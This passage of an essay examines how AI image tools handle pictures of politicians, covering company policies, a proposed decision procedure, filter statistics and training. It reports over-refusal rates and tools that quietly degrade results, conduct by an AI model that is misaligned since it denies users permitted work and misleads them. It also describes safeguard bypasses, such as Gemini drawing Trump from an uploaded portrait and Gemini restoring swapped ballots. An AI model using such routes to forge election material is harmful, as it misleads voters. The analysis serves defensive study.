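By March 2026 OpenAI was also letting users make videos from photographs of other people if they attested that those people had consented. It applied tighter limits to these videos than to characters, but it now relied on the user's word for consent. OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, before the height of the midterm campaign, so the app's opt-in rule was never tested in a general election.

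**Campaign messages.** The rule about use has lasted longer. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) forbids people to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging", including images and video, for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The company also refuses political advertisements on its own platform, and since October it has returned cartoons when users ask for pictures of election interference.

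OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* allows campaigns to use ChatGPT for tasks such as internal memos, research, translation and logistics, and for help with a speech or slogan that a person will deliver. They may not use it to create campaign emails, robocalls, personalised advertisements or messages for particular groups of voters, even if a human checks each one before it goes out. The policy also bans fake endorsements and "deceptive synthetic media". The restrictions apply to every user and cover implied as well as explicit advocacy. OpenAI says they are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt.

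OpenAI gives no number or other test for "scaled". If Keller's staff remove the shine from her forehead in one portrait and print it on 40,000 leaflets, they have made one picture for a very large audience. OpenAI advises campaigns to ask whether they are building a workflow that produces or adapts messages at scale, or that automates their distribution, which suggests the leaflet is allowed. But the main usage policy simply lists "political campaigning" among its forbidden uses. The rules are also unclear about a citizen who draws one unkind cartoon of Keller the week before the vote. The cartoon might count as "scaled" messaging only if thousands of people shared it.

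The rule also limits scale without regard to honesty. It forbids a campaign from mass-producing accurate illustrated messages, but only its undefined phrase "deceptive synthetic media" covers a single forged clip, which could do far more harm. Limiting scale is a reasonable response to mass automated persuasion, but it helps little in deciding whether a particular picture of a politician is acceptable.

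Midjourney forbids using its images for political campaigns or to try to influence an election, at any scale. Read strictly, the rule covers most satire of candidates, because people who mock candidates usually hope they lose votes. Meta introduced a narrower ban in November 2023, when it barred political advertisers from using the generative features in its advertising software, according to Asia Business Outlook's *Meta prohibits use of its GenAI tools for political campaigns*. The ban did not cover pictures they made elsewhere.

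OpenAI also supports S. 1213, the federal deepfake bill, which exempts satire and parody. OpenAI's own policies have no such exemption, and the company could add one to remove much of the doubt about whether cartoons are allowed.

### What xAI restricted in January 2026

xAI tightened Grok's rules on pictures of real people because of sexual images, and the new limits reflect that. Around the turn of the year, users asked Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs. Valverde (2026), in *xAI Restricts Grok Image Editing Amid Global Deepfake Crackdown*, cites a Reuters count of at least 102 requests in ten minutes to put people into bikinis. Most of the targets were young women, though some were celebrities and politicians. The British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations.

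Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that on 14 January the company announced it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The block applied to all users. A restriction on generating images of undressed people applied only in places where such images are illegal, according to SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026). Valverde adds that xAI limited image generation and editing to paying subscribers so that it could trace abusers through their payment details.

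In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that researchers who spoke to WIRED thought the filters had reduced "undress" images of real people, although users still got explicit material by describing it indirectly.

These limits protect politicians from one serious kind of abuse but allow every other kind of edit. They would allow the tears that the White House added to Nekima Levy Armstrong's face, since she was fully dressed. They would also allow an edit that put a full hall behind Keller or showed him in handcuffs. A rule about clothing is comparatively easy to enforce because a checker only has to look at the picture, which wouldn't show whether the hall was really full.

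SpaceXSI's August policy covers more than the January limits did. It bans deceptive impersonation, defamatory depictions, and portraying someone "in a false light", a legal term for giving a seriously offensive and untrue impression of them. The forged hospital promise would break at least one of these rules. The policy has no section on elections or candidates, but it forbids fabricating endorsements and evidence, which could cover a fake picture of an unknown poll worker throwing away ballots. The "false light" rule is a less helpful guide to satire. A lawyer would probably say that the sinking ship is safe because nobody would take it as fact, but an ordinary user has no reason to know that.

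### Who should decide what people may create?

*Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, Jang's defence of the March 2025 changes, rests on the claim that staff at AI companies "should not be the arbiters" of what other people create. Besides the hidden downsides of refusals, Jang argued that staff can foresee little, since each launch turns up good uses that nobody in the company had imagined. If a company protected some public figures and not others, it would have to judge who was "important enough", so OpenAI let people decide for themselves through the opt-out list. Jang expected the policy to change as evidence came in. Willison wrote that the point about arbiters resonated with him.

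Midjourney's history supports Jang's worry about leaving such choices to executives. The company answers to no electorate, and it decided which leaders its users could mock, partly for commercial reasons. In a *Washington Post* report quoted by the artist Tim Boucher, David Holz said Midjourney restricted satire of China's leaders because he wanted to "minimize drama" and because access for people in China mattered more than other users' ability to make satire. When Midjourney later blocked American politicians too, Boucher asked who had chosen them and by what criteria.

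Critics reply that the looser rules burden people who never asked for them. UTS argued that a tool that is easier to use, more powerful and less restricted makes existing fears about deepfakes worse, and pointed to a flood of pictures of public figures. An opt-out also requires the person depicted to know about the form and fill it in for each company that has one. A ruler who dislikes cartoons could use such a form to block them, gaining the same protection that Holz gave China's leaders as a business decision.

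Jang wanted the policy to treat everyone equally regardless of status, but the opt-out form is for public figures. A reader of the original post asked about opt-outs for "normal" people. The question matters in politics because forgers also depict poll workers and voters.

OpenAI's staff continued to make these decisions in 2025. They chose to permit public figures by default in ChatGPT, block them by default in Sora, and ban campaign messages produced at scale, and they can grant partners exceptions case by case. This doesn't contradict Jang, who never argued for having no limits, but it weakens the idea that a company can hand the judgement to somebody else, because choosing a default is itself a judgement and most people never change the default.

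Jang's argument is strongest on questions of taste. An employee in San Francisco has no special ability to judge whether a joke about an Irish candidate goes too far, and shouldn't try. But a company can test whether viewers would think a picture shows something that really happened, by showing it to people and asking them. Staff can reasonably decide that question, provided they publish the test and let users appeal. OpenAI offers appeals against its enforcement decisions. Midjourney tells its users that its decision-making "is not a democracy", though it adds that it takes their feedback very seriously.

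## Writing a rule that a model can apply to each request

A model that receives a request about Keller has an instruction, perhaps a photograph, and any other text from the user. This information usually doesn't show who is asking or where the picture will end up. A rule is therefore usable only if it can be applied with that information alone and different people applying it reach the same answer.

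OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the rules should be clear enough for one reader to answer a realistic request in a way that another reader recognises as clearly within or outside them. A ban on "misleading" or "offensive" pictures without further detail fails this test, because two careful employees could disagree about many requests.

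### Four places to draw the line

The easiest rule to write is a ban on pictures of candidates, like Midjourney's 2024 block on Biden and Trump. A program only has to compare each request with a list of names, and a complete list treats every party alike. But the rule would stop Keller's own staff from using the tool to remove the shine from her forehead. It would still let them crop the photograph to show only the audience and have the tool fill the empty seats, because no candidate appears in the picture.

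A rule about the act depicted might ban pictures of politicians committing crimes and recordings of them saying things they never said. It targets the most damaging content, and a checker can compare a finished picture with a short list of forbidden scenes. But it would block a cartoonist's request for Keller picking a taxpayer's pocket, which shows a crime but is a familiar way to satirize taxes. It would also let her campaign add people to the hall's seats in a picture, because showing a seated audience isn't forbidden.

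Rules about form ban realistic pictures and allow drawings. Since October 2026, OpenAI has applied one to a single subject through stylisation, which means returning a drawing or cartoon when the user asks for a realistic picture. The company says it wants to make people less likely to mistake an imagined scene of election interference for documentary evidence, while leaving room for illustration and social commentary. If a company extended this rule to all pictures of politicians, the model wouldn't have to recognise anyone or guess at motives. But a newspaper couldn't brighten its own photograph of Keller, because the result would still be realistic. The rule would also allow a drawing of Keller telling her supporters that the polls close at noon, which could lose her votes even though it isn't realistic.

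The last option is a rule against making anything false that a viewer would take for a record. The rule needs the word "false" because viewers rightly take a brightened photograph for a record of the evening. It permits ordinary retouching and the sinking ship, and it forbids the full hall. Its weakness is that the model often lacks the facts to apply it. Suppose a sign behind Keller is out of focus, and a user asks the tool to make it read "Keep the hospital open". The edit is a restoration if the sign did read that and a forged campaign promise if it didn't, and the model can't tell which from the photograph.

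### The questions in order

A tool can combine these rules by using each one where it is reliable. The procedure below is reconstructed from the laws, company rules and experiments described so far, and is not any company's policy.

1. Is the person real and political, or does the picture seem to be evidence about a vote? If neither, the tool's ordinary rules apply.
2. Does the edit change a factual claim that the picture makes? If not, carry it out.
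3. Would the result mislead an ordinary viewer once the caption is gone? If not, carry it out.
4. Could a changed form serve the user's purpose? If so, make that instead and tell the user what is different.
5. If none of these has settled the matter, refuse and explain why.

The order of the steps matters because the procedure should grant most requests in its early steps. The name filters of 2024 instead blocked requests before anyone had looked at what the picture would show.

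"Political" has to cover more than famous names. The model may not know a council candidate's face, but a podium, a rosette or the words "our campaign" are good clues. The question also mentions evidence about a vote so that it covers an unknown poll worker with a bin full of ballots. Mistakes in deciding who counts as political do limited damage if the company's ordinary rules protect private people from realistic fakes at least as well as this rule protects political figures.

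To decide whether an edit changes a factual claim, the tool needs the original picture and a ranking of edits like the one for retouching, from brightening to adding people. It should compare each result with the photograph the user first uploaded. Otherwise a user could fill Keller's hall ten seats at a time, and each step would look small. A picture generated from text alone has no original, so any realistic scene in it is a new claim, and the tool should then consider what viewers would believe.

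To answer that question, the tool should judge the picture as it would appear alone on a phone, with no title, account name or surrounding jokes, because a repost removes those cues of satire. It should assume an ordinary viewer, since a few people will believe almost anything. A company could make this standard exact by showing sample pictures to a few hundred people and setting a limit, perhaps one in ten, on how many may mistake a false scene for a real one. The limit would be arbitrary, but it would give staff a specific number to debate.

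A changed form, such as a cartoon, an invented politician, a tighter crop or a voice that is audibly an impression, should be hard to undo. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, in which researchers asked a tool from the video company Runway for an image of someone tampering with postal ballots. The tool drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers then asked Google's Gemini to put the ballots back, and it did. Ahmed concludes that an outright refusal may sometimes be better. A cartoon is harder to reverse than swapped ballots because the whole scene has to be redrawn, but an editing model can do that too. The second tool therefore has to run the same checks on whatever a user uploads.

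### Weighing the fake against the joke

Behind these questions is a comparison of two expected values. A tool should decline a request when

$$p_d \times H > p_l \times B$$

where $p_d$ is the chance that the picture will deceive people, $H$ is the harm if it does, $p_l$ is the chance that it will serve a legitimate purpose, and $B$ is the benefit if it does. A picture counts towards $p_d$ even if its maker was only joking and somebody else later passed it off as real.

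A tool can't estimate these chances for one stranger, but it can consider everyone who might send the same words. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) recommends that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, imagine 1,000 different users sending a message and choose the best response to all of them, because its answers work more like policies than individual choices. Some requests are so dangerous that the model should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the result to hurt others. Others are fine even if most senders mean ill, because the possible harm is small.

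Suppose 1,000 people ask for a realistic picture of Keller asleep at a public meeting about the hospital. In this example, with numbers invented to show the method, 50 of the pictures deceive voters and the other 950 serve as jokes or illustrations. Each useful picture provides 1 unit of benefit, and each deception does 40 units of harm, since it may mislead thousands of people. Per request, the expected harm is 0.05 × 40 = 2 and the expected benefit is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Because the expected harm is greater, the tool should not make the realistic picture.

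Now suppose the tool offers a cartoon. The joke loses a little, so each useful picture is worth 0.8. Only two cartoons in 1,000 deceive anyone, perhaps because somebody redraws them as photographs. The expected harm falls to 0.002 × 40 = 0.08 and the expected benefit to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. A cartoon therefore cuts the harm by 96 per cent and the benefit by only a fifth. The tool should draw it, because the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm, while a refusal would produce neither and score zero.

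The cartoon is also the safer choice if the guesses are wrong. With the same chances, the verdict on the realistic picture would change if each deception did less than 19 units of harm instead of 40, and nobody can measure the harm of a political fake that precisely. The verdict on the cartoon would change only if each deception did more than 380 units of harm.

Askell and colleagues list several factors that should affect how much a possible harm weighs, and most of them apply to Keller's case. The harm from a forgery that appears the night before the vote is harder to reverse than the harm from one that appears in March. A fake that reaches a whole state is worse than one shared in a group chat. Keller's consent reduces the harm to her but not to the voters.

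Askell and colleagues also count how much difference the model's help would make. This makes refusal harder to justify for a company whose users can download an open model and produce the same fake at home. But if every company decided that its refusals therefore made no difference, the most convenient tools would all make forgeries because the others did. In Askell and colleagues' own example, a user asks for detailed instructions for making dangerous gases. They want Claude to hesitate even though the user might well find the instructions elsewhere.

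### The procedure on difficult requests

| Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keller's staff want the shine off her forehead in her portrait | Carry out | Voters would believe the same things about her |
| Keller wants to look fifteen years younger on a leaflet | Change: lighter retouching | A voter who met her the next day would be surprised, and her consent doesn't alter that |
| Her staff want the hall to look full | Change: a head-and-shoulders crop | The crowd would be false, while a tight crop gives no information about turnout |
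| A reporter wants to read the blurred notes on her podium | Change: ordinary brightening and enlargement | The model would have to invent the words |
| A cartoonist wants Keller speaking on a sinking ship | Carry out | Viewers would see the joke without a caption |
| A comedian wants her cloned voice to promise to close the hospital and buy lifeboats | Change: an audible impression | Someone could cut the recording after "hospital" |
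| A blogger wants a photograph of Keller hugging her opponent | Change: two portraits with a visible border, or a cartoon | Some voters would think that the two had met and made a deal |
| A supporter wants a governor who died last year on stage, endorsing Keller | Change: a drawing | Voters could take it for an older photograph of a real endorsement |
| A user uploads a photograph of a little-known council candidate and wants him asleep at a meeting | Change: a cartoon | Voters have seen few real pictures of him to compare it with |
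| A teacher wants a realistic clip of Keller's hospital promise for a lesson on deepfakes | Change: an invented politician | The lesson still works, and a pupil could post the clip |
| Someone wants a photograph of a poll worker tipping Keller's ballots into a bin | Change: a drawing | It would look like evidence of fraud, though it shows no politician |
| Someone wants a news bulletin in which a presenter announces Keller's withdrawal | Refuse | Voters might stay at home, and it is hard to think of an honest use for it |
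| Someone wants a drawing of Keller telling her supporters to vote on Wednesday, a day late | Refuse | The wrong date misleads people in any style |

Nine of the thirteen verdicts are changes, mainly because harder requests make a more interesting table. In ordinary use, far more requests would resemble the first one.

The teacher has the best reason to complain. Pupils would pay more attention to a forgery of a politician they know, and the teacher is probably telling the truth, but the tool can't check. Askell and colleagues think that a model can usually give people the benefit of the doubt about who they are, but may decline a request that would do enough harm if the claim were false, even when the person is honest. The teacher also has a good alternative, which is to show the class a famous deepfake already in circulation, together with the correction. A researcher who needs new, realistic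 fakes of real candidates to test a detector has no such alternative. A company could handle that case through a separate agreement with the researcher's university rather than through a claim typed into a chat window.

How long ago a leader died affects whether a clip could mislead viewers. A clip of Abraham Lincoln taking a selfie in Keller's audience would not confuse anyone, because viewers know that he lived before mobile phones. The governor who died last year could really have met Keller, and voters may not remember the date of the death. Brazil's electoral court avoids this question by treating dead, living and fictitious people alike, but its rule would also cover the Lincoln clip if it helped or hurt a candidacy.

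Whether the tool should draw the two rivals hugging depends on the setting. If the blogger had asked for a picture of them riding a tandem bicycle on the moon, the tool should draw it. A handshake in a plausible hotel lobby is much milder but also much more believable, so a tool that looks only for shocking content would wrongly treat the moon picture as the riskier of the two.

The verdict on the drawing of Keller giving the wrong date shows the limits of stylisation, which helps when viewers might mistake the picture for evidence but not when the words themselves are harmful. Likewise, the bans in OpenAI's policy on election interference and on discouraging people from voting apply to cartoons.

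### Firm rules or explained judgement

A company can train a model to follow this procedure as a set of fixed commands, or it can explain the reasons behind it and let the model work out the answer. OpenAI and Anthropic lean towards different approaches in the documents they have published on model behaviour in general.

OpenAI gives every instruction a level of authority. "Root" rules, which are mostly prohibitions, rank highest, and nobody can override them. OpenAI's instructions for particular products come next, followed by instructions from developers who build on its models, then from users. Guidelines rank lowest, and a model can drop them when the context calls for it, such as the one against swearing when a user asks for a realistic pirate. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. For grey areas, OpenAI adds lists of considerations and sample answers, usually one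 that follows the rule and one that breaks it.

OpenAI says it writes detailed guidance partly to make its models more predictable. Even a very capable model has only the current conversation to work from, and OpenAI argues that specific guidance reduces variation between answers to similar requests. Detailed guidance also lets people outside the company object to particular rules and debate which pictures the model should refuse. They couldn't do this if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", because the model would be making all those decisions itself.

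Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, and they try to give a reason for every rule they keep. They compare Claude to an experienced professional who doesn't need a checklist. They also worry that a model trained to follow a narrow rule even where it helps nobody may conclude that it is the sort of entity that protects itself first, and act that way elsewhere. On this view, an image model trained never to alter a politician's face might become needlessly reluctant to alter anyone's.

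Anthropic favors firm rules in three situations, which are when mistakes are so serious that predictability is essential, when the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, and when flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate it. The forged bulletin about Keller's withdrawal fits all three. It could keep people from voting, a model can't easily judge how many, and a forger would readily invent a detailed story about a media studies course to get it made. Anthropic's seven absolute prohibitions cover such things as weapons capable of mass casualties and illegitimate seizures of extreme power, but not election forgeries.

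Judgement works much better than a fixed rule for edits to Keller's portrait. A rule like "never change a person's expression" would have stopped the White House from adding tears to Nekima Levy Armstrong's face, but it would also stop a campaign from opening Keller's eyes in a group photograph where she blinked. A model that applies the reason the tears were wrong can refuse the first edit and allow the second.

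OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches may be converging, though people disagree about this. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026 and organised it around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, which sounds much like Anthropic's position. But Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm still means respecting "firm safety boundaries" as well as considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the values remained rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character, and that "if anything the contrast widened".

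Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Examples about political pictures could have the same problem. A company that trained its model on the sinking ship and the forged withdrawal would learn only that the model can handle those two cases. The full hall, the teacher and the dead governor would be more useful examples, and a company should publish its answers to them even if some readers disagree.

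A political image tool probably works best with a few firm rules and judgement for the rest. The firm rules should prohibit false information about how to vote and realistic announcements that a candidate never made. OpenAI's Model Spec already includes a suitable general commitment not to allow the use of its models for "eroding participation in civic processes". Retouching, satire and invented scenes require judgement, so the guidance on them should give reasons and worked examples.

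Even a clear policy doesn't guarantee consistent answers. In the Brennan Center's first round of tests, one version of ChatGPT declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo, offered to add a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark, and refused to remove it. The faster version removed the watermark when the researchers asked. By October, Ahmed writes, OpenAI had fixed this, and the fast version drew a cartoon of the memo while the slower one refused. A model that spends less time on a request has less chance to work through a series of questions, which is another reason to keep the most important rules simple.

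When a model changes or declines part of a request, it should tell the user. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be open about any way it isn't helping, even if it keeps its reasons private, and never to present a deliberately worse result as its best effort. If a tool quietly leaves out the detail that made a scene incriminating, the user can't tell whether the omission was policy or a mistake, and has no specific decision to appeal.

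### Equal treatment across parties

Whatever rule a company adopts, changing only the politician's party should not change the decision. If a tool will draw Keller on a sinking ship, it must also draw her opponent on one, and if it refuses to make her hall look full, it must refuse to do the same for him. Askell and colleagues include equal and fair treatment among many values for Claude to weigh against one another. For political pictures, equal treatment should be a requirement that other values can't outweigh. A tool that makes forgeries for only one side does more damage than one that makes them for both, because the other side can't reply in kind, and a tool that mocks only one side in effect helps the other side's campaign.

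Some differences between requests justify different answers. If Keller promised to close the hospital and her opponent didn't, a poster quoting the promise is accurate about her but false about him. Equal treatment can also lead to unequal numbers of refusals. Republicans paid for most of the AI-made advertisements that researchers counted in 2026, and if one party's supporters ask for more forgeries, a fair tool will refuse more of their requests. Testers can check for equal treatment by sending matched requests that differ only in the politician and comparing the responses.

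Bias could most easily enter when a model judges whether people are likely to believe an image. Suppose Keller's party has a reputation for cutting hospital budgets and her opponent's has one for expanding them. A model might predict that voters would believe a realistic picture of Keller padlocking a hospital door, and refuse to make it, but make the same picture of her opponent because it seems too absurd to fool anyone. Both predictions could be accurate, and the tool would still have protected only one candidate. It would be safer for the model to consider whether the scene is physically possible and whether it looks like a photograph, but not whether it seems like something the politician would do. This makes the predictions slightly less accurate and means refusing a few jokes, but requests about either candidate get the same answer.

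A tool should also apply the same rule whether a fake helps or hurts a candidate. California's blocked law covered only fakes that hurt a candidate.

Opt-out lists create a less obvious inequality. If Keller fills in OpenAI's form and her opponent doesn't, users can mock only the opponent. A company could reduce this problem by letting politicians opt out of realistic pictures but not cartoons.

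## How image tools are trained and filtered to follow the rule

Suppose a member of Keller's staff uploads the photograph of her half-empty hall and types "fill the empty seats". The tool should offer a tight crop instead, but an image editing model can't make that offer because it always returns a picture. So companies put a chat assistant in front of it and filters around it.

Developers describe these safeguards in system cards or model cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities, risks and tests. OpenAI's cards go into some detail. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) name the same safeguards in a few words each, such as "safety filtering", and give no figures for how well any of them work. Both list harmful content that Google tries to prevent, including hate speech and harassment, but the list doesn't mention elections,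 impersonation or public figures.

### One request, stage by stage

The staff member's request could pass through six stages, although neither company describes using all six.

In the image model that OpenAI released in September 2026, a language model checks the text of each request and blocks those that break the company's policy before they reach the image system. This would probably stop a request for a news bulletin announcing Keller's withdrawal. But "fill the empty seats" contains no name and no forbidden act, and a theatre might send the same words with a picture for its brochure.

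Many tools then rewrite the instruction in more detail. FIBO-Edit, an openly released editing model used in the experiments in *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026), has a second model look at the picture and write a structured description of it and of the planned edit. For Keller's photograph, that description might mention a campaign speech and a packed hall, which would make the problem much easier to spot. Rewriting can also remove information. In 2024, testers found OpenAI's tool deleting politicians' names. The model draws from the rewritten text, so a company should check the text again after the rewriting.

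A face matcher would turn each face in the uploaded photograph into a list of numbers, compare it with stored lists for known politicians, and report a match if two are close enough. Keller may not be on file, and adding every council candidate in the country would produce more false matches, because each comparison carries a small chance of one. If that chance were one in a million, a file of 10,000 politicians would wrongly match about 1 per cent of ordinary faces. Even a correct match shows only that the woman is Keller, not whether the requested edit is harmful or a harmless one, such as removing the shine from her forehead.

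None of the OpenAI or Google cards describes matching faces to politicians. OpenAI's March 2025 card describes a cruder check that sorts uploads into pictures of realistic children, realistic adults and neither. At launch users could not edit photographs of children, and OpenAI tuned the check to classify a face as a child's when in doubt. In a test it recognised 97 per cent of the children but only 78 per cent of the adults, so it might have stopped a young-looking candidate from editing her own photograph.

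The assistant has more information than a text check, since it has the photograph, the instruction and the rest of the conversation. It could infer from the podium that a full hall would be a false claim about a political event. But an assistant that can refuse also refuses too much. OpenAI tested its March 2025 tool on thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat its safeguards. With only the filters on, the failure rate was 4.5 per cent for harmful compliance and 5.9 per cent for wrongful refusal. When OpenAI also let the assistant refuse, harmful compliance fell to 2.9 per cent and wrongful refusal rose to 14.4 per cent. On prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, the assistant made little difference to either rate.

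Generating an image can introduce changes the user didn't ask for, which no earlier stage could have detected. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that Google's newer model is less likely to make such changes.

The last stage checks the finished picture. OpenAI uses a model that it trained to reason about its content policies, and blocks the picture if the model finds a violation. This can catch nudity or gore however the user phrased the request. But a hall whose empty seats have been filled would look like any other campaign photograph, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the checker compares the result with the original. OpenAI's September 2026 card describes a more promising safeguard, which analyses the uploaded picture and the prompt together to look for malicious edits. The empty seats and the instruction to fill them are each harmless alone, so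 only a check that receives both can identify the deception.

For its video tool Sora, OpenAI also ran the output frames, a transcript of the soundtrack and a written description of the scene through its safety models. A transcript would include Keller's promise to close the hospital, but it wouldn't show whether she ever made that promise.

### The 2025 gap in Gemini

A refusal that depends on a name can be bypassed with a photo. In 2025, after Google had improved Gemini's photo editing, a reporter asked Gemini for a picture of Donald Trump. It refused, replying that it could not create images of recognisable people. She then uploaded his official portrait and asked for a new picture of the person in it, without naming him, and Gemini produced a recognisable picture of Trump. Digital Camera World's *Google’s AI refuses to generate deepfakes… unless you give it a photo* adds that the same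 request failed the next day, but a reworded one still produced a picture that could pass for him.

The reporter wasn't sure whether Google had begun to fix the problem or she had seen a rare lapse, and the company had not replied when she wrote the article. One person's test can't show how often this happened. The most likely explanation is that Gemini reacted to the name in the text, and the second request identified him only by the picture.

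Google may have narrowed the gap by changing how Gemini handled uploaded faces. By October 2025 Gemini was drawing some politicians by name anyway, so this inconsistency mattered less. Any rule that a name triggers would have the same weakness, which matters most for people like Keller, whom a model can depict only from an uploaded photograph.

### How much the filters catch

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) gives separate results for the prompt check and the image check. OpenAI wrote prompts on many subjects, designed to produce forbidden pictures, and ran them through the image model. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI measured how many of the forbidden ones its two checks would have stopped. The image model has a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons and can search the web before it draws.

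| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures drawn from hostile prompts | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these that the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures that both checks missed | 27 | 58 |

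Each check catches some pictures that the other misses. In standard mode, 3.9 per cent of the forbidden pictures escaped both. That is more than the 2.9 per cent expected if their errors were unrelated, so the checks have a few weaknesses in common.

Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden pictures, but the filters caught a smaller share of them, probably because those that remained were borderline and therefore the hardest to detect. In both modes, between 0.8 and 0.9 per cent of all pictures were forbidden and got past both checks.

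OpenAI's September card reports that one version of the new model let through 0.35 per cent of political pictures, compared with 1.06 per cent for the April model. These percentages correspond to one picture and three pictures out of 282, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. The political category may not include most forgeries of politicians, because OpenAI counts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a miscellaneous category, where the same version let through 1.64 per cent. That category also includes religious satire, so OpenAI treats some mockery as a harm to prevent.

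Neither of the 2026 cards reports wrongful refusals. A tool that refused every picture of a politician would get a perfect score on the political test.

### Why most blocks would be mistakes

OpenAI's tests used prompts designed to cause harm, but most people who edit a politician's picture probably want something harmless. Even if a filter is accurate, most of the requests it blocks in ordinary use will therefore be legitimate.

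Suppose that 0.1 per cent of a million edits of politicians' pictures, or 1,000, are deceptive. A filter that catches 95 per cent of these, about what OpenAI's two checks achieved in standard mode, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the legitimate edits would catch 950 deceptive edits and flag 19,980 legitimate ones.

| | Deceptive edits | Legitimate edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
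| Filter allows | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 blocks are correct, which is 4.5 per cent. In general,

$$\text{share of blocks that are correct} = \frac{b\,c}{b\,c + (1-b)\,f}$$

where *b* is the proportion of edits that are deceptive, *c* is the proportion of deceptive edits that the filter catches, and *f* is the proportion of legitimate edits that it wrongly flags.

Even if the filter caught all 1,000 deceptive edits, the share of correct blocks would rise only to 4.8 per cent. Reducing wrongful flags helps much more. OpenAI's March 2025 filters had a wrongful refusal rate of 0.4 per cent on prompts meant to reflect ordinary use, and at that rate 19 per cent of the blocks would be correct. The 0.4 per cent rate covered all subjects, and filters may make more mistakes with politicians. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one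 legitimate edit in 1,050.

The result also depends on how common deception is. If 5 per cent of the edits were deceptive, as might happen with pictures of one candidate on the night before a vote, the same filter would be right 71 per cent of the time. A company could reasonably make its filters stricter at such times and relax them afterwards.

OpenAI's tools produce 4 billion pictures each week. If one in a thousand were an edit of a politician's picture, the filter in the example would block about 80,000 legitimate edits a week and still let through 200 deceptive ones.

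A filter can still be worth running even if most of the edits it blocks are legitimate. This one blocks 21 legitimate edits for each deceptive one, so it does more good than harm if a deceptive picture does more than 21 times as much damage as a legitimate edit does good. A realistic picture of a poll worker throwing away ballots could easily meet that test, but a slightly over-retouched portrait would not. A company should therefore set a separate threshold for each kind of picture.

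It could also use the fast filter only to select requests for a slower check. If the second check were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated to the first's, it would block about 900 of the 950 deceptive edits and about 400 of the 19,980 legitimate ones, so 69 per cent of the blocks would be correct. OpenAI's two checks shared some blind spots, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

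### Training an assistant to apply the rule

A developer has to train an assistant to offer better alternatives, such as a tight crop for Keller's staff, because filters can only block pictures.

The most basic method is supervised fine-tuning, which shows the assistant example requests with good replies and adjusts it until it gives similar replies. Google's model cards list this among their safety measures. If the examples are mostly refusals, the assistant may learn to refuse acceptable requests too. When every example about a senator ends in a refusal, the easiest pattern to learn is to refuse any request that names the senator. The assistant will then probably refuse to show the senator on a sinking ship as well as to forge the senator's withdrawal.

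Paired examples reduce this risk by changing only the feature that matters. One request might ask for a crowd of supporters behind Keller and the other for a crowd of penguins. The politician and the photograph are the same in both, so the assistant can learn to answer them differently only by considering what viewers would believe. Other pairs should get the same answer, such as requests to fill the hall for Keller and for her opponent. The developer also has to vary which politicians appear in the forgeries and which in the jokes. If Keller always appeared in the forgeries and her opponent in the jokes, the assistant could learn to refuse even harmless edits of Keller.

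In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes several replies to one request, a grader scores each against the written rule, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose the assistant writes four replies to "fill the empty seats". One fills the seats and scores 0, two refuse without explanation and score 0.3 each, and one offers the crop and scores 1. Only the offer to crop beats the average of 0.4, so training makes it more likely and the other replies less likely. Google's cards list reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback", where the critic is presumably another model that does the scoring. Google doesn't say in them whether any of this training covered political pictures.

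The assistant learns the grader's mistakes during training. If the grader gives high scores to refusals about politicians because they look safe, the assistant will refuse more often. To score an edit, the grader also needs both the original picture and the new one, because the new one alone doesn't show that the seats were originally empty.

A developer can also reward replies that replace a forbidden request with a permitted one. OpenAI trained its April model's thinking mode to do this and credits the training with reducing the share of forbidden pictures from 22.0 to 6.7 per cent. Part of the difference may come from thinking mode's reasoning before it draws. OpenAI counted a picture as safe if it broke no rule, even if it was no use to the person who asked.

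### Training for equal treatment

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined paired requests with a grader to reduce political bias in text. They gave models the same instruction about matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan or socialism and capitalism. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam.

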